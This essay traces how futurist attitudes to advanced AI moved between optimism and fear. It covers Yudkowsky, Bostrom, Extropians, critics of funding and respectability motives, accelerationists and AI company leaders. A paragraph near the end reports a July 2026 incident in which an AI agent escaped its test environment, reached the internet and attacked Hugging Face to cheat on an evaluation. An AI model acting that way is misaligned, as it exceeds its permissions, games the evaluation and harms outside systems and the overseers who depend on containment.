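Many of the people who knew the arguments best were not among the most afraid, which suggests that arguments alone did not produce the fear. In 2001 Goertzel praised *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". By 2010 he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and in 2015 he was still calling himself a tremendous AGI optimist. Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008 about whether an AI would improve itself very quickly. Two years later Goertzel listed Hanson among the knowledgeable futurists who rejected the Scary Idea, along with Kurzweil and, more surprisingly, Bostrom. Goertzel was glad that belief in the Scary Idea was "restricted to a rather small subset of the futurist community".

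People reacted differently to the same arguments partly because they started from different assumptions. The smiley-face example alarms those who picture an AI as a machine maximising a score, but seems silly to those who picture it as a child to be raised. People who want to live to see the Singularity have more reason to hurry than people who care mainly about the next billion years. They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Yudkowsky wanted proof that an AI was safe before anyone built it, while Goertzel wanted proof that it was dangerous before he would stop. Neither side was neutral, since Goertzel had a project to defend and the Institute's staff had a mission. Hopeful forecasts also affected people differently, and Joy came away anxious after hearing Kurzweil's in 1998.

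Others accepted the danger but drew a different practical conclusion. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on doing the safety work first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that building AGI sooner was pointless without knowing that the plan led somewhere good.

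Not everyone who became afraid did so by weighing the arguments. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a June 2022 post on the forum of the effective altruists (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), criticized an essay in which Yudkowsky had written as though everyone was virtually certain to die soon. The post said the essay was getting more attention than it deserved because people have "a strong tendency to give Yudkowsky's views weight", and its author could not imagine a similar essay by anyone else having nearly as much effect. Trusting someone who has thought about a problem for twenty years can be sensible, but if a thousand people are worried because they trust one man, their number adds very little to the evidence that he is right. People who found the reasoning weak also had less reason to stay on the forums where it was the main topic, so members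 may have agreed partly because those who disagreed had left.

The timing is another problem for this explanation. Yudkowsky had his realisation in 2002, and Bostrom published the case for safety over speed in 2003, yet as late as 2010 Goertzel described the believers as a small group. Then, within about a year of *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were all warning the public about AI. Goertzel found no big idea in the book that Yudkowsky had not already put forward. He attributed the change to Bostrom's sober academic style and to recent successes in AI, which had made people ask whether Google had already built a thinking machine.

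## The case that warnings brought respectability, money and influence

Some critics give far more weight to Bostrom's academic respectability than Goertzel did. They argue that futurists came to stress danger because warnings brought them attention in universities, money from philanthropists and influence over policy, which their earlier enthusiasm had not.

Some people may have chosen to sound frightened because it brought respectability, money and influence. Or the people who gave warnings may have been sincere, and their groups grew because donors and officials rewarded them, while optimistic groups stayed small. Much of the evidence that critics offer for the first explanation supports only the second, which doesn't require anyone to have planned it.

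### Gleiberman's Trojan horse

The most detailed version of this case comes from Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), a draft chapter issued as a working paper, she calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She thinks its leaders used charity for the world's poor to lead people towards much stranger goals, such as superintelligent machines, digital minds and the colonisation of space.

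Gleiberman's account begins in the late 1990s, when the Extropians' hostility to government and unrestrained optimism had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted universities and governments to take them seriously. Bostrom, the British philosopher David Pearce and James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, distanced themselves from the Extropians through new organisations, beginning with the World Transhumanist Association. In 2002 Hughes wrote what she calls "an important strategy document", which advised transhumanists to stress safety and fairness.

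In her account, the movement then tried to present itself as a humanitarian cause in two ways. The first appealed to hope, and still sounded like the old optimism. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told potential donors that smarter-than-human AI could solve cancer, AIDS, world hunger and poverty, and asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research to end ageing, argued that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that almost never kill the young, so curing ageing would save more lives than any other work.

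The second way was to talk about preventing extinction, and Gleiberman thinks it worked far better. She attributes its success to "inoculation", which means admitting your project's faults before critics can point them out. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone is hard to dismiss as a naive enthusiast. She describes the strategy as "inverting transhumanism's techno-optimism to instead focus on safety", while its advocates kept calling for the same technologies.

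She also explains how a warning can promote the thing it warns about. A writer argues that if superintelligence might be possible within fifty years, which nobody can disprove, then we had better start preparing. By this point his readers are discussing how to build the machine safely and have skipped the question of whether anyone should build it. If he adds that somebody is bound to build it, a ban looks pointless and funding the most careful builders looks sensible. Gleiberman takes the first part of this analysis, about the if-then argument, from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who called such reasoning "speculative ethics".

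Gleiberman is right that the people who gave the warnings still wanted the technology. She quotes Bostrom saying in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence, and Nate Soares writing in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. But both men said this openly, and it follows from what they believed about the value of the far future, so it is poor evidence that their warnings were a disguise.

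Her paper also predates the book in which Soares and Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. In 2023 she could reasonably write that effective altruists opposed any halt to AI development. By 2025 two of the best-known people she discusses were calling for a halt, which would be odd if the warnings were meant to get the technology built.

### What her documents show

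*The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) is the most important source for the claim of a deliberate strategy, but it supports only part of that claim. Hughes was certainly worried about the movement's reputation. He reported an early 2002 poll in which 56% of the Extropians who answered called themselves libertarians or anarchists. He also described a scandal in 2000, when he revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. Members argued about whether to expel it until the ring's owner shut the ring down. The World Transhumanist Association later passed a resolution against racial doctrines. The embarrassment in these examples came from politics and had little to do with optimism about machines.

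At the end of *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes wrote that the only way to "reassure skittish publics" was state regulation that answered to voters. He argued that trade unions would accept automation more readily if their members could count on retraining and a safety net, and that people would accept expensive life-extension treatments if the state subsidised them. He thought such policies would slow innovation in the short term but help it in the long term. When he posted the paper to the Extropians' list, he told subscribers that dealing with equity and safety would help them attract "a larger, broader audience".

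Gleiberman is right that Hughes, a prominent transhumanist, recommended safety as a way to win support. But Hughes meant inspections, subsidies and public accountability, and he wanted the public to be less afraid. He did not advise transhumanists to warn that AI might exterminate humanity, and he closed by hoping for "a positive, progressive vision of a sexy, high-tech future".

The paper was not an agreed plan either. Hughes wrote that he met Bostrom at the conference where he presented the first draft. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who had helped write the Association's founding documents, told the list in January 2002 that the paper was important but he did not agree with its conclusions. Some Extropians suspected Hughes of trying to use the Association to advance the left. He did become its secretary, so his views carried weight, but people argued about them as his personal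 opinions.

Talk of extinction also predates the 2002 strategy paper, so the paper cannot be the origin of the warnings. Bostrom and several dozen collaborators began work on the *Transhumanist Declaration* in 1998 and published a first draft in 1999. Its fifth point says it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia" prevented the benefits of technology, and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. Max More and other leading Extropians contributed to the text. Gleiberman could answer that the search for respectability began with the Association itself and that the *Declaration* was an early product of it, which would be consistent with the dates.

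Hughes's later account fits badly with the idea of a single plan. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), he wrote that the Association had given up the "millennial and apocalyptic message" in trying to make transhumanism mainstream, and that Singularity enthusiasts had picked up that message and outflanked the Association. He described the Singularity Institute's attempt to build a friendly AI that would protect humanity as "a form of magical thinking". He also wrote that in 2009 libertarians and Singularity enthusiasts campaigned to take over the Association's board and pushed out its left wing.

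Hughes was on the losing side of that fight, so he had reason to be harsh. But he thought the Singularity Institute was an obstacle to his strategy, so its warnings are hard to explain as a result of that strategy. He added that the Institute's main backer was the libertarian billionaire Peter Thiel. With that backing, the most alarmed organisation in the movement was poorly placed to free transhumanism from its libertarian reputation, if that was the purpose of talking about catastrophe.

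Bostrom fits the respectability account better, because he belonged to both camps. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, writes that he joined the Extropians' list as a graduate student, co-founded the Association in 1998 and began to recast transhumanist ideas for analytic philosophers. Hughes reported at the time that the Association wanted transhumanism recognised as an academic discipline. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Crary criticises them for not mentioning that the ideas behind it had circulated in Silicon Valley decades earlier.

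Yet much of this search for respectability had nothing to do with fear. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom traced the movement to distinguished thinkers, including Francis Bacon, Isaac Newton and Immanuel Kant. A respectable history, a journal and a post at Oxford would have helped a hopeful transhumanism just as much. Gleiberman observes that futurists also replaced "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion" and "AGI" to get away from their fringe reputation, and the Singularity Institute dropped the word from its name in 2013. More careful vocabulary could help futurists be taken seriously whether their message was cheerful or grim.

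### Other critics, and a history without a plan

Gleiberman treats the fear as a change of presentation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres saw hardly any change to explain. In 2024 they published a history of the ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI. They call these ideologies TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Singularitarians expect and want the Singularity, and modern cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe.) *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

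Gebru and Torres think utopia and apocalypse belonged together from the start, as they do in many religions. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on their work to criticise AI safety for neglecting Black people, adds that members of these movements are still developing AGI, and that the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". Yudkowsky reasoned similarly in 1999, when he wanted to build AI before anyone could build nanotechnological weapons. But he gave up that race a few years later, so the description fits the founders of some AI companies much better than it fits him.

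Some also object to the label because it groups opponents together. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out that it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to go faster. They share some intellectual roots and some hopes for the far future, but common roots can't explain why only Yudkowsky became frightened. An idea's origins in eugenics also don't show whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, although they are a good reason to ask whom the idea's advocates have in mind when they talk about the future of humanity.

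In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker pays less attention to who influenced whom. He argues that the futures favoured by technology billionaires rest on bad science, and that the billionaires use them to make the growth of their companies look like a moral duty. On this view, both the hopeful and the frightening futures exaggerate what the technology can do. His case therefore depends on technical claims that could turn out to be wrong, whereas Gleiberman's account of the movement's tactics could be correct even if superintelligence arrived next year.

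The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) makes the most cautious claim about motives, writing in *Insidious Imaginaries* that a fixation on AI risk serves the industry's interests "intentionally or coincidentally". He thinks the effect is harmful either way, so he does not have to show that anyone planned it. He also acknowledges that effective altruism and the academic study of existential risk include people who disagree with one another.

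Gleiberman sometimes falls back on this position herself. She calls the mainstreaming of transhumanism a strategy, but she also says that many effective altruists fail to acknowledge that they are promoting the technologies they warn about, and that some of the harm they do may be unintended. People can't really carry out a strategy without knowing it, though they may be helping with someone else's.

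Taillandier's history suggests how the same events could have happened without anyone planning them. The Extropians preferred a story about individual liberty, in which the main question is what a person may do with his own body and mind. Extinction hardly matters to that story, but it is the worst possible outcome in one about pursuing everyone's interests over the long term. Someone who moved from the first story to the second would start to talk about catastrophe without having decided that it was good publicity. *Cosmos-politanism* takes a similar approach to a longer period, and treats transhumanism since the First World War as a series of serious proposals for world order, from a Marxist world state to a society run entirely by markets.

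This kind of history describes the change well but doesn't explain why one story prevailed. Gleiberman, who thanked Taillandier for comments on her draft, at least offers a cause. The two accounts are compatible if several stories were circulating and money helped determine which spread.

### When the money came

If money produced the fear, the money should have come first, or people should at least have been able to see it coming. Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002 doesn't fit that explanation. The Singularity Institute was poor, and its appeal to donors that year was still hopeful. His warnings took a long time to bring in money, and by his own account his new caution lost him respect.

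| Year | Views | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Yudkowsky decides that his earlier design would have killed everyone | The Singularity Institute asks for small donations, promising solutions to disease and poverty |
| 2003 | Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, and the Institute turns towards safety | The Institute remains small |
| 2012 | Many of the Institute's staff expect disaster unless somebody solves the problem of an AI's goals | Thiel is the main backer, and Hughes finds few enthusiasts giving more than "a couple of dollars" |
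| 2016 | *Superintelligence* has been out for two years | Open Philanthropy gives the renamed Institute, MIRI, $500,000, and about $5.5 million to launch a centre for safe AI at Berkeley |
| 2017 | Concern about AI is well established among effective altruists | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $3.75 million over three years and OpenAI $30 million |

Open Philanthropy, which manages Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's giving, made the first of these grants fourteen years after Yudkowsky changed his mind. Thiel's support started earlier, in about 2006, but still several years too late to have caused the change. In 2012 Hughes was puzzled that people who expected killer machines were giving so little to prevent them. Warnings may have become a good way to raise money by 2017, but they had been a bad one for most of the previous fifteen years.

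Money came too late to create the first believers, but it could have increased their number. Once Open Philanthropy was paying for research posts, a graduate who was worried about AI could make a career of it, while one who looked forward to the Singularity had to find another job or join a company. Gleiberman describes young effective altruists taking this path into technical AI research and AI policy. Their fear could be sincere and still owe its spread to a few rich donors. This would also help explain why an argument that was complete by about 2003 had so few followers until the mid-2010s.

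Gleiberman's evidence about the purpose of the grants is mixed. She lists $8,346,600 for research on rejuvenation through blood exchange and $2,970,000 for mapping the brain as examples of applied research done in the name of safety. But her own references show that the funder listed the brain-mapping grant and the early grants for work on ageing under scientific research, and did not describe them as protection against extinction. This makes it unlikely that the funder was trying to pass off transhumanist projects as safety work.

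The grant to OpenAI is much better evidence. Open Philanthropy made it under the heading of risks from advanced AI, and in 2017 it gave OpenAI eight times as much as it gave MIRI. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which set off an industry-wide race to build larger models. Gleiberman also cites Pieter Abbeel, whose research was supported by safety grants and who later co-founded a company that makes robots for picking goods in warehouses. Fear of AI evidently helped to fund its development, but we cannot tell from the sums whether the donors wanted this result or misjudged how OpenAI would behave.

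### Whether fear sells AI

Critics often make a separate claim, that when an AI company's executive says his product might end the world, he is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. Investors may hear a promise of enormous profits, and governments may conclude that they need to work with the company. The warning can have these effects even if the executive is not a transhumanist and knows none of the history.

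According to Grba, warnings also help leading companies argue for a rule that would protect them from smaller rivals and from anyone who gives models away. The companies say that not every developer can be trusted to build a safe AGI, so only prominent firms with strong internal controls should have a licence to try. Grba adds that an engineer who warns that his own product is dangerous ought to lose credibility, but people tend to admire his conscience.

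The companies' publications suggest that they sell mostly with hope. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analysed 14 texts by leading figures in the AI industry. The most common themes were a nearly utopian future and the idea that technology drives social progress, and ten of the texts combined the two. One is a 2024 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which the paper interprets as an attempt to counter dystopian worries with an overwhelmingly positive picture. The sample is small, and a company may use a different tone with senators than with the public. But even Gebru's institute, a critic of the industry, mocks its executives for promising utopia "any day now" at a cost of seven trillion dollars.

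Like the warnings that Gleiberman criticises, the hopeful essays present advanced AI as coming whatever we do. That belief may be what really helps the companies, since it gives a customer or a minister a reason to act now, whether he is excited or afraid.

The record on licensing doesn't fully support either side. In May 2023 Altman urged US senators to set up an agency to license the most powerful models, which fits Grba's account. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. If he had wanted licences to shut out competitors, he was now opposing the policy that would have done so. A cynic could reply that he had never wanted licences, and had asked for regulation when asking made him look responsible and regulation seemed unlikely.

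Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", by which he meant frightening people into passing laws that would suit it. He was making the critics' argument from the opposite political side, on behalf of an administration whose goodwill the company needed. A company that calls its own product dangerous also gives regulators and plaintiffs something to quote, and may put off a hospital or a bank that wants dependable software. These drawbacks make it harder to treat frightening talk as publicity with no downside, though they don't prove that the warnings are sincere, because companies sometimes misjudge their own interests.

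Benefiting from a belief does not show that the belief is false or that the person holding it is pretending. A company that sells smoke alarms gains from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman uses Gebru and Torres's label and shares their low opinion of the ideas behind it, but he thinks that both the "doomers" and the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, "sincerely believe" in what they propose.

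### Documents that could settle it

Most of this argument rests on published texts, which people wrote for an audience, so private ones would test it better. The correspondence of Bostrom, Pearce and Hughes between 1997 and 2003 might show whether anyone proposed talking about extinction to win over academics and donors. Gleiberman would be largely right if they were relaxed about the danger in private while sounding alarmed in public. If they were already worrying in private before they had an audience, she would be largely wrong about how the warnings began.

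The useful evidence on the Singularity Institute is its tax returns and its letters to donors, compared year by year. If income rose soon after the letters became more frightening, that would suggest the staff had at least learned which appeals raised money. Grant applications and their earlier drafts would show whether researchers added talk of catastrophe to projects they already wanted to do.

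The claim that the warnings are marketing depends on what people inside the AI companies say to one another. A memo recommending talk of extinction as a way to raise the share price would be strong evidence for it, and a memo from the legal department urging executives to stop such talk would be strong evidence against it.

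## The case that the community divided and optimism survived

Both explanations so far assume that futurists as a group became more frightened. On a third account, the hopeful and the fearful, who had shared a conference, a vocabulary and some donors, instead went separate ways around 2012. The fearful kept the research institute and its forums, so anyone who follows only those sees hope fade. The hopeful carried on elsewhere, and people who share their outlook now run or finance some of the companies that build AI.

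### The Singularity Summit and the sale of a name

In 2006 the Singularity Institute, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of technology. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the talks, lists the programmes up to 2012. About 25 people spoke each year, usually to an audience of more than 800. In the first year Bostrom lectured on AI and existential risks, and Max More asked whether superintelligence would bring "superwisdom". In 2007 Yudkowsky spoke on the challenge of Friendly AI, and Goertzel gave a talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

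By 2010 the Institute was publishing its case that a carelessly built AI would probably be a disaster, but someone who knew it only through that year's conference would have thought it a hopeful organisation. None of the titles of the 21 talks and panels in the archive mentions risk, danger or extinction, and only one mentions Friendly AI. Titles are a rough guide, since a speaker on brain research could still discuss its dangers at length. Goertzel spoke about using AI against ageing, a biologist about a mouse that regrows tissue, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, about a new approach to AGI. Yudkowsky spoke on "Simplified humanism and positive futurism".

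Joshua Fox, who had followed the Institute since 2005, argued in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that the Summit had always been off-topic for the Institute. It put admired scientists and inventors on stage, and their presence made the Institute seem serious, whether or not they agreed with it.

Meanwhile Kurzweil had become the driving force behind Singularity University, founded in 2008, which teaches students and business leaders about fast-improving technologies from a campus at a NASA research park in California. He was also officially on the Institute's board until 2010, but a commenter on Fox's post who had looked through the minutes said that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil had not known he was a member for most of that time. The two organisations may never have been as close as their similar names and Kurzweil's board membership suggested.

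Fox thought they had almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity", by which Kurzweil meant accelerating change and Yudkowsky meant an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky called the University's work "technoyay". Fox thought the work was worthwhile, but said it had little to do with the end of human life as we know it. One reader objected that the Singularity, in Kurzweil's sense, required exactly this work of preparing people for accelerating change, and Fox partly agreed.

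On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the Institute's brand and web domain. It planned to add its own subjects to the programme, including energy, medicine and design. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help him hire mathematicians and computer scientists. The Institute then renamed itself MIRI, which also removed the words "artificial intelligence" from its name. Fox recalled that software companies had avoided that phrase since the field's disappointments in the early 1990s.

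One of the Institute's donors was delighted. He commented that giving stage time to people "who didn't really agree with us" had been bizarre, and said he would probably donate more now. That is one person's opinion, but it shows how a conference can lose its hopeful speakers without anyone becoming less hopeful. The Institute kept its researchers but gave up the name and a large audience, which both went to the people who were more cheerful about technology.

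The sale was friendly, and the two sides expected to produce the Summit together for some years. The Institute did not give up on good outcomes. Fox described MIRI's aim as making a good intelligence explosion more likely and a bad one less likely, and he called the next step a "much much better human future".

### The Extropians who did not change their minds

Kurzweil has barely moved. He called his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and in it he kept to his old date of 2045.

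Max More has continued to argue against pessimism, although he accepts more precautions than his opponents tend to notice. His 2023 essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" reproduces the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight things that must all be true if AI is to destroy humanity. For example, the AI must have real intelligence, be able to act in the world, and be impossible to control. If each of the eight has a 50% probability, multiplying them gives about a 0.4% chance of disaster.

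The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, replied that there are many routes to catastrophe, so their probabilities should be added instead. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each give about 19%. Multiplying the eight probabilities is also a problem because the conditions are not independent. An AI that is clever and able to improve itself is more likely to be hard to control. Some conditions, such as the AI being the only one of its kind, don't seem necessary for a disaster. At 90% each, the eight conditions give 43%, so the reassuring result depends mostly on the probabilities a reader chooses.

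More replied in the comments that he had been uneasy about the multiplication himself and had gone on to list obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He agreed that adding made sense for AI's dangers as a whole, but not for the one AI doom scenario he had been writing about. He also denied wanting to rush. He favoured holding AI's makers and users liable for harm, with product recalls and insurance, and admitted that these measures would slow development compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central agency for AI because he expected it to behave like the American nuclear regulator and block useful work.

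This is close to More's position of 1996, when he wanted both to surge ahead and to be careful. He has kept writing about the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, where he began a series in June 2025 with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and followed it with "The Non-Singular Singularity". The titles suggest he doubts there will be a sudden break. People who expect gradual change have usually been less afraid.

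In January 2026 several old Extropians met online to debate these issues. Natasha Vita-More, the organiser, had invited people in *AI and Human Change* (2025) to hear "four longtime friends with different views", namely herself, More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky. On her website, *The Human+ AI Project*, she argues that Yudkowsky treats a possibility as a certainty. She also criticises examples such as the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that turns everything, people included, into paperclips because it has no other goal. She objects that such examples assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

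In Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a self-declared transhumanist reviews the debate. Kurzweil predicted in an opening interview that people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not science proves that it is. Max More argued that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AGI could help. Yudkowsky's opponents wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards, so that one might catch what another missed. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He said he would count the result as a success if humanity survived, even if it meant a conventional war.

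The debate is useful evidence because these people were arguing about the same questions on the same mailing list in the late 1990s. Of the four, only Yudkowsky is known for reversing his view. But the sample is tiny, and Vita-More, who is on the hopeful side, chose it. Extropians who became frightened and drifted away would not have been on her list of speakers.

### Accelerationists and the heads of AI companies

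The loudest optimism of the 2020s came from people with much more money than the Extropians. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) connects it with effective accelerationism, a movement whose name plays on effective altruism. Andreessen looked forward to an "intelligence takeoff" and to a world in which physical goods cost as little as pencils. He argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder.

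404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes Marc Andreessen's claim that society has suffered six decades of a "demoralization campaign" against technology. He listed "existential risk" among the names the campaign has used, along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics". Meyer wrote that he supported techno-optimism, but that Andreessen spent most of the manifesto's 5,000 words attacking opponents and dismissed every position between his own and the opposite extreme.

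Some of this sounds like the Extropians. Max More had also written against "cultural negativism", and in 2000 he too had said that people who held technology back would be complicit in death. The resemblance does not show that Andreessen got his views from them, and the two men differed on risk management. Andreessen named it as an enemy, whereas More wanted courts and insurers to do it.

The heads of the leading AI companies are harder to assign to either side. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei complained that people took him for a "doomer" because Anthropic, the company he runs, does so much research on risk. He said he studied the risks because they were the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future. He described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could make great biological discoveries like gene editing come ten times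 as fast. He did not expect it to transform the world in days, because experiments take time and some problems need data that nobody has.

Amodei also explained why he usually said little about the benefits of AI. He thought market forces would deliver most of them anyway, while effort could change the risks. In his view, an AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist, and talk of uploaded minds and space travel puts most people off. He made an exception in this essay because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people.

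A community's publications may not reflect its members' mood. The Extropians' rule of optimism gave frightened members a motive to hide their fear. Amodei describes opposite pressures, which lead a hopeful person to write mainly about danger. If others in his position felt them too, a count of worried and cheerful texts would exaggerate the optimism of the 1990s and the pessimism of the 2010s.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has been less restrained. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was less weird than one might have expected. According to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he wrote that the Singularity "happens bit by bit". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that all would be well. Mowshowitz thought that, by default, it clearly would not.

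In July 2026 Altman went further, telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that the results would be "hugely positive", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The previous week, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The incident panicked people who already feared advanced AI. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thought it proved less than they feared, since the models were still pursuing a task that humans had set and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

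Altman's Singularity is much tamer than Vinge's. It begins while people are still in control and daily life feels normal, so almost any new capability can count as a sign of it. In 2013, Fox suggested dropping the word "Singularity" because it had come to mean little more than enthusiasm for new technology. Altman has brought it back in a sense that makes hope easier, because a Singularity that people hardly notice as they live through it is not very frightening.

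### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom, who had done more than anyone except Yudkowsky to spread the fear, has turned to the benefits of superintelligence and the harm of delaying it. In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), he argued that life could still have meaning if machines did all the work and nobody lacked anything. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asked how soon to build superintelligence if we consider only people who are alive now. He compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He answered the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day.

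His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

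(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. At a 95% chance of extinction, the average is still 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years, and 70 is more than 40.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. An average also hides a lot when there is a 95% chance that everybody dies immediately.

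Bostrom's more realistic models allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In a simplified version, 1% of people die each year, the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a good launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which outweighs the 1% of people who die in the meantime. But each further year of research reduces the risk by less, and after eight years the gain from waiting another year no longer outweighs the deaths. Bostrom likewise finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the danger is very high and safety research is slow. For many cases he recommends moving fast until AGI is within reach and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use.

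In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reacts with shock to Bostrom's paper, which he regards as an argument for accelerationism, though he counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his own views on AI. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for the chance of living to a thousand, and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of humanity. He also complains that Bostrom can disown the conclusion whenever he likes by saying that he only worked out what follows from one moral view.

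Bostrom did attach that warning, in a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk as well, but had set this aside for future work "which might never get done". In 2003 he had already pointed out that speed would matter a great deal to someone who cared mainly about existing people. He has therefore changed which of his two calculations he publishes, and the new paper doesn't show that he has come to think AI is safer. Haggstrom is right that this choice has consequences, because busy ministers will probably skip the note.

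### Expecting either extinction or paradise

The same person can be both hopeful and fearful about advanced AI. In his paper, Bostrom takes a high risk of extinction seriously and still wants the technology within years. Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence* makes the general point that the people most worried about AI also expect a friendly superintelligence to do enormous good.

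Hope and fear go together because both depend on how powerful a person expects AI to become. A machine able to cure ageing would have to understand and manipulate living things far better than we do, and the same ability would let it kill us. Suppose one person expects AI to matter about as much as the internet, and values the best outcome at +10 and the worst at −10. Another expects superintelligence and values them at +1,000 and −1,000. If both think the two outcomes equally likely, both expect zero on average, but the second is far more hopeful and far more afraid. Someone who thinks AI is hype will be neither. People can therefore become both more hopeful and more afraid just by becoming convinced that superintelligence is possible.

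Much of the writing on existential risk defines catastrophe by reference to a hoped-for future. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which counts anything that stops humanity from reaching a vast and technologically advanced future as a catastrophe. Somebody without that hope could still fear extinction, but would not consider a stable, comfortable and modest future a disaster. Hopeful arguments also often start from a fear. More's case for AGI begins with everyone dying of old age, and few people content with a normal lifespan would feel the same urgency.

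Even Yudkowsky and Soares have not entirely given up hope. They want a treaty of unlimited duration against superintelligence, but Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced geniuses. This hope is for humanity and offers little to anyone now middle-aged, whereas the Extropians of the 1990s expected to live to see the future they hoped for. Those who came to want a long halt lost some of that personal hope, even where they remained hopeful for humanity.

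Sorting people by a single text can be misleading. Someone who had read only Amodei's 2024 essay would call him an optimist, but might call him a pessimist after reading only his second long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes the second essay as a warning about imminent risks. It covers AI that turns against its makers, AI in the hands of bad people, the concentration of power and the loss of jobs. Haggstrom called the first essay inspired. He commended Amodei's openness about risk in the second, but objected to Amodei's insistence that pushing ahead with more capable AI is the only way to go.

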